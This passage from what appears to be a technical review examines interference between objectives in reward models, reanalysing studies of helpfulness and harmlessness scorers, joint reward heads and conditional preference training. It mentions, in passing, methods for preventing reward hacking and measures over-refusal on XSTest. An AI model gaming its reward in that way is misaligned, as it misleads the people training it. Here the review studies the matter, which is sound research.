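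On IFEval, the researchers compared COVER with fixed weights equal to the averages of COVER's weights over training. Neither was clearly preferable, since COVER scored higher for instruction following (0.714 against 0.676) but lower for helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

COVER works too slowly to stop a sudden collapse. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 without COVER. On MBPP, the decline was gradual and COVER reduced it from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. The best target also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, although the runs with equal weights varied widely. The target of 0.40, which was best for the small model, made the early fall in accuracy worse.

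### One reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness

Bradley-Terry reward models can also show interference before anyone uses them to train a language model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 such models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, using six networks from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each network and each of three seeds, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. The mixed model returns a single score fitted to the pooled labels, so the study tests pooling labels rather than adding separate scores.

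The table gives average accuracy on tests where the reward model has to choose the better of two responses.

| Test | Harmlessness model | Helpfulness model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy (ordinary instructions) | 18% | 87% | 88% |
| LLMBar Neighbor (attractive answers to the wrong question) | 74% | 23% | 21% |
| Refusals Dangerous (should refuse) | 96% | 0.2% | 42% |
| XSTest (should refuse) | 99% | 12% | 86% |
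| XSTest (should respond) | 6% | 91% | 64% |

These accuracies also limit how often the two specialized models can agree on which response in a pair is better. If one model is right on 87% of pairs and the other on 18%, they can agree on at most 30%. On the dangerous requests, they can agree on at most 4%. These pairs are far from typical because each contains a refusal and a compliant answer, but they are the cases that a combination rule has to settle.

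Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives interfere, because the mixed model often does worse than the specialist for the task. However, a specialist can do well on one of these tests without judging responses accurately. The harmlessness model ranks the refusal higher in nearly every XSTest pair, whether the request is dangerous or only looks dangerous, and the helpfulness model nearly always ranks the compliant answer higher. Averaged over the two kinds of request, the specialists score 52% and 51%, about the same as guessing. The mixed model scores 75% and is the only one of the three that distinguishes the two kinds to any useful degree.

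The same problem affects retention, which the study defines as the share of responses the mixed model judges correctly among those that at least one specialist judges correctly. Retention averages 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. When the specialists disagree on almost every pair, one of them is right on almost every pair, so retention is nearly equal to the mixed model's accuracy. On the dangerous requests, for example, retention is 0.43 and accuracy is 0.42.

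Accuracy on held-out conversations from the training dataset gives a fairer comparison, because each model faces the kind of label it trained on.

| Network | Average of the two specialists | Mixed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 points |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 points |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 points |

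Here the mixed model is consistently worse, but the difference nearly disappears in the largest network. This may be because a larger network is better at inferring from the conversation which question the raters were answering. The three GPT-2 networks do not show the same trend. Their differences are 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from smallest to largest, so the evidence that size helps comes from one family of networks. All of these networks are small by current standards.

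### When harmlessness training helps with helpfulness

The LLMBar tests measure whether a reward model prefers the answer that follows the instruction, even though the wrong answer is often more polished. Contrary to expectation, harmlessness training gave 74% accuracy on LLMBar Neighbor, while helpfulness training gave only 23%. Harmlessness models also did better, by smaller margins, on tests of factual accuracy and of staying on topic. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading answers.

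The helpfulness model's accuracy on pairs is 23%, far below guessing, so it consistently scores the attractive wrong answer higher. The harmlessness model is just as consistent in scoring the worse answer higher on ordinary instructions, where its accuracy is 18%. A less flattering possibility is that the harmlessness model simply gives low scores to the kind of elaborate response that helpfulness raters reward, which would help when that response is wrong and hurt when it is right. On the more natural LLMBar comparisons, which were not built to mislead, the harmlessness model scores 44% and the helpfulness model 61%.

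The mixed model lacked this advantage, scoring 21% on LLMBar Neighbor, slightly below the helpfulness model. Adding the two specialists' scores might work better if the harmlessness model had the larger score gaps on these pairs, but the study does not test this.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the networks. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training objective. Of the neurons selected for either specialist, about half were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons per layer.

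They then set the selected neurons to zero. In the harmlessness model, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness model, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that the neurons serve one objective and inhibit the other.

The results fit a simpler explanation, that removing important neurons makes a reward model's choices more random. That would raise a specialist's accuracy on the other objective if it had been wrong almost every time. On nearly every test with two responses, accuracy moved toward 50%, whether it started above or below. The harmlessness model's accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on XSTest requests that it should refuse, and rose from 6% to 33% on those that it should answer.

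The evidence from the mixed model is stronger. Setting the shared neurons to zero lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons that only one specialist relied on lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but that is not enough to explain so large a difference.

In a further experiment, they copied the activations of these neurons from each specialist into the mixed model, one specialist at a time. A test scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and 0.38 for random neurons, as one would expect if the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests, the average for shared neurons was −0.04, too close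 to zero to support any conclusion.

### Separate outputs on a shared network

Sharing a network can also help. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two kinds of output, minimizing the sum of their losses. A pairwise head learns from chosen and rejected responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. An attribute head uses a squared-error loss to predict numerical ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Each kind of label therefore has its own output, unlike in the mixed model above, where one score has to fit both.

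Joint training improved the attribute head on RewardBench with both networks and both amounts of data.

| Network and number of pairwise comparisons | Attribute head trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The pairwise head of Gemma 2B also improved, from 68.2 to 72.8 with 400,000 comparisons and from 64.2 to 71.0 with 40,000. With the smaller dataset, the largest gain was in safety, from 66.2 to 81.1. Joint training uses both sets of labels, while each baseline uses only one, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

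Zhang and colleagues support these results with two theorems. One of them relates the two outputs. For some constants c and ε and for every response,

average attribute score ≥ c × pairwise score − ε

The theorem assumes that the network's features are bounded, that their covariance matrices are invertible, and that the features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses are, on balance, associated with higher ratings. Zhang and colleagues infer that a high pairwise score guarantees a decent attribute score. This guarantee is weak unless ε is small. Bounded features and fixed heads make both scores bounded, so an inequality of this form holds for any c if ε is large enough. The inequality also does not imply that the response with the higher pairwise score has the higher attribute score.

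According to the other theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower mean squared error than separate training when there is enough data, because both datasets carry information about the parameters that the heads share. But the proof assumes that one setting of those parameters is correct for both heads. This excludes interference, which arises when the objectives need different settings.

The theorem is therefore compatible with the shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found. Joint training should help when the labels mostly agree and each kind of label has its own output. It is more likely to hurt when a small network has to fit opposing labels with one score.

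### Adding the two heads

Zhang and colleagues also tested averaging a Bradley-Terry score with attribute scores. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, used them to choose the best of up to 405 responses, and scored the choices with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The prompts came from a different dataset than the training comparisons.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the pairwise and attribute models separately and averaged their scores, the average picked worse responses than a pairwise model alone. Averaging did much better with two heads on a shared network, where it did not hurt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse result to the weak attribute model, which is plausible, since they had few ratings to train it on. The difference in scales may also have contributed, because the average mixes a logit with predicted ratings.

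On the shared network, the pairwise head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, so the benefit came mostly from training the heads together rather than from adding their scores. The shared network ranked similarly under PPO training, but the average of the separately trained models did better than it had in the best-of-N test and beat two published methods for preventing reward hacking. A poor combined score can therefore do more harm in best-of-N selection than in PPO training.

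### Training on conflicting pairs

The image experiments by Jang and colleagues come closest to testing opposed labels directly. Their method, MCDPO, gives the image model a record of which objectives each image in a pair won or lost. They report that MCDPO trained only on conflicting pairs did better than ordinary DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs, and that ordinary DPO made the model worse on conflicting pairs. They also report that MCDPO beat its competitors with 18% of the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3% for the larger SDXL.

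These results show that a model can learn useful information from conflicting pairs if it is given the outcome on each objective. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because choosing only conflicting pairs changes how the labels relate to each objective. In the earlier example with independent gaps on two objectives, the image with the higher total is more beautiful by an average of 0.56 standard deviations across all pairs and 0.33 across conflicting pairs. Ordinary DPO on conflicting pairs alone should therefore still improve beauty, at a little under 60% of the usual rate.

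Suppose instead that the overall choices are unrelated to beauty, as the near-zero correlation in Jang and colleagues' data suggests. If a developer keeps only the pairs in which the chosen image is less beautiful, every label trains the model to make less beautiful images, even though the full dataset favors neither more nor less beautiful ones. A decline in beauty after training on conflicting pairs can therefore come from the selection, so it does not show that ordinary DPO has the same effect on the full dataset.

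Jang and colleagues also compared MCDPO with specialist models trained on one objective each, and found that the single conditional model ranked images about as accurately as the specialists did. At least for these objectives, one network could learn all of them when it was conditioned on the target outcome.

Language models can take such instructions too. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the desired weights in the prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and trained one model on the corresponding weighted sums. The choice of training weights mattered more for some objectives than for others. Training on mostly balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it gave the model a much narrower range of trade-offs than training on mostly extreme weights did.

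One method keeps shifting training toward the objective weights on which the model currently does worst. The resulting model matched or beat methods that train several models, including one that trains a separate model for each set of weights, with about a tenth of that method's training compute. Some of the apparent conflict between objectives therefore depended on which weights the model was trained on.

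### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much of the interference comes from adding Bradley-Terry scores, researchers would have to hold almost everything else constant. They could train one Bradley-Terry scorer per objective and use the same frozen scorers in every run. They would also start every run from the same language model, use the same prompts, and compare the results at equal KL divergence from that model. Separate raters would judge each objective, because researchers can't detect a scorer's errors by using the scorer itself. Training on each objective alone would show how far its ratings fall without competition from the others.

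Only the scaling and the combination rule would then vary. A few further comparisons would cover the remaining explanations.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce the interference |
|---|---|
| Mismatched scales | Standardize the scores, or fit the weights to overall verdicts |
| The additive rule | Combine the same scores with another rule, such as the log-sigmoid |
| The Bradley-Terry loss | Use scorers trained on ratings, with similar accuracy and spread |
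| Faulty training | Pick the best of many samples from the starting model, by the same combined reward |
| A real conflict | None of these, if the model cannot write responses that do well on both objectives |

Several studies cover part of this design. The translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues isolates the effect of scale well, but its rewards were not Bradley-Terry scores. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* includes single-objective runs and tests many combination rules, but it does not use Bradley-Terry scores either. Tanwar and Atanasova used Bradley-Terry models but pooled the labels.

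The log-sigmoid experiment by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues comes closest to testing for interference between objectives. It compared the log-sigmoid rule with a weighted sum on the same two Bradley-Terry scorers, and gave the sum its best weight, which would have roughly corrected any constant mismatch of scale. But it measured success on both objectives jointly, so the results don't show whether either one fell during training. Measuring each objective separately, and repeating the runs with scorers trained on ratings, would provide most of the missing evidence.
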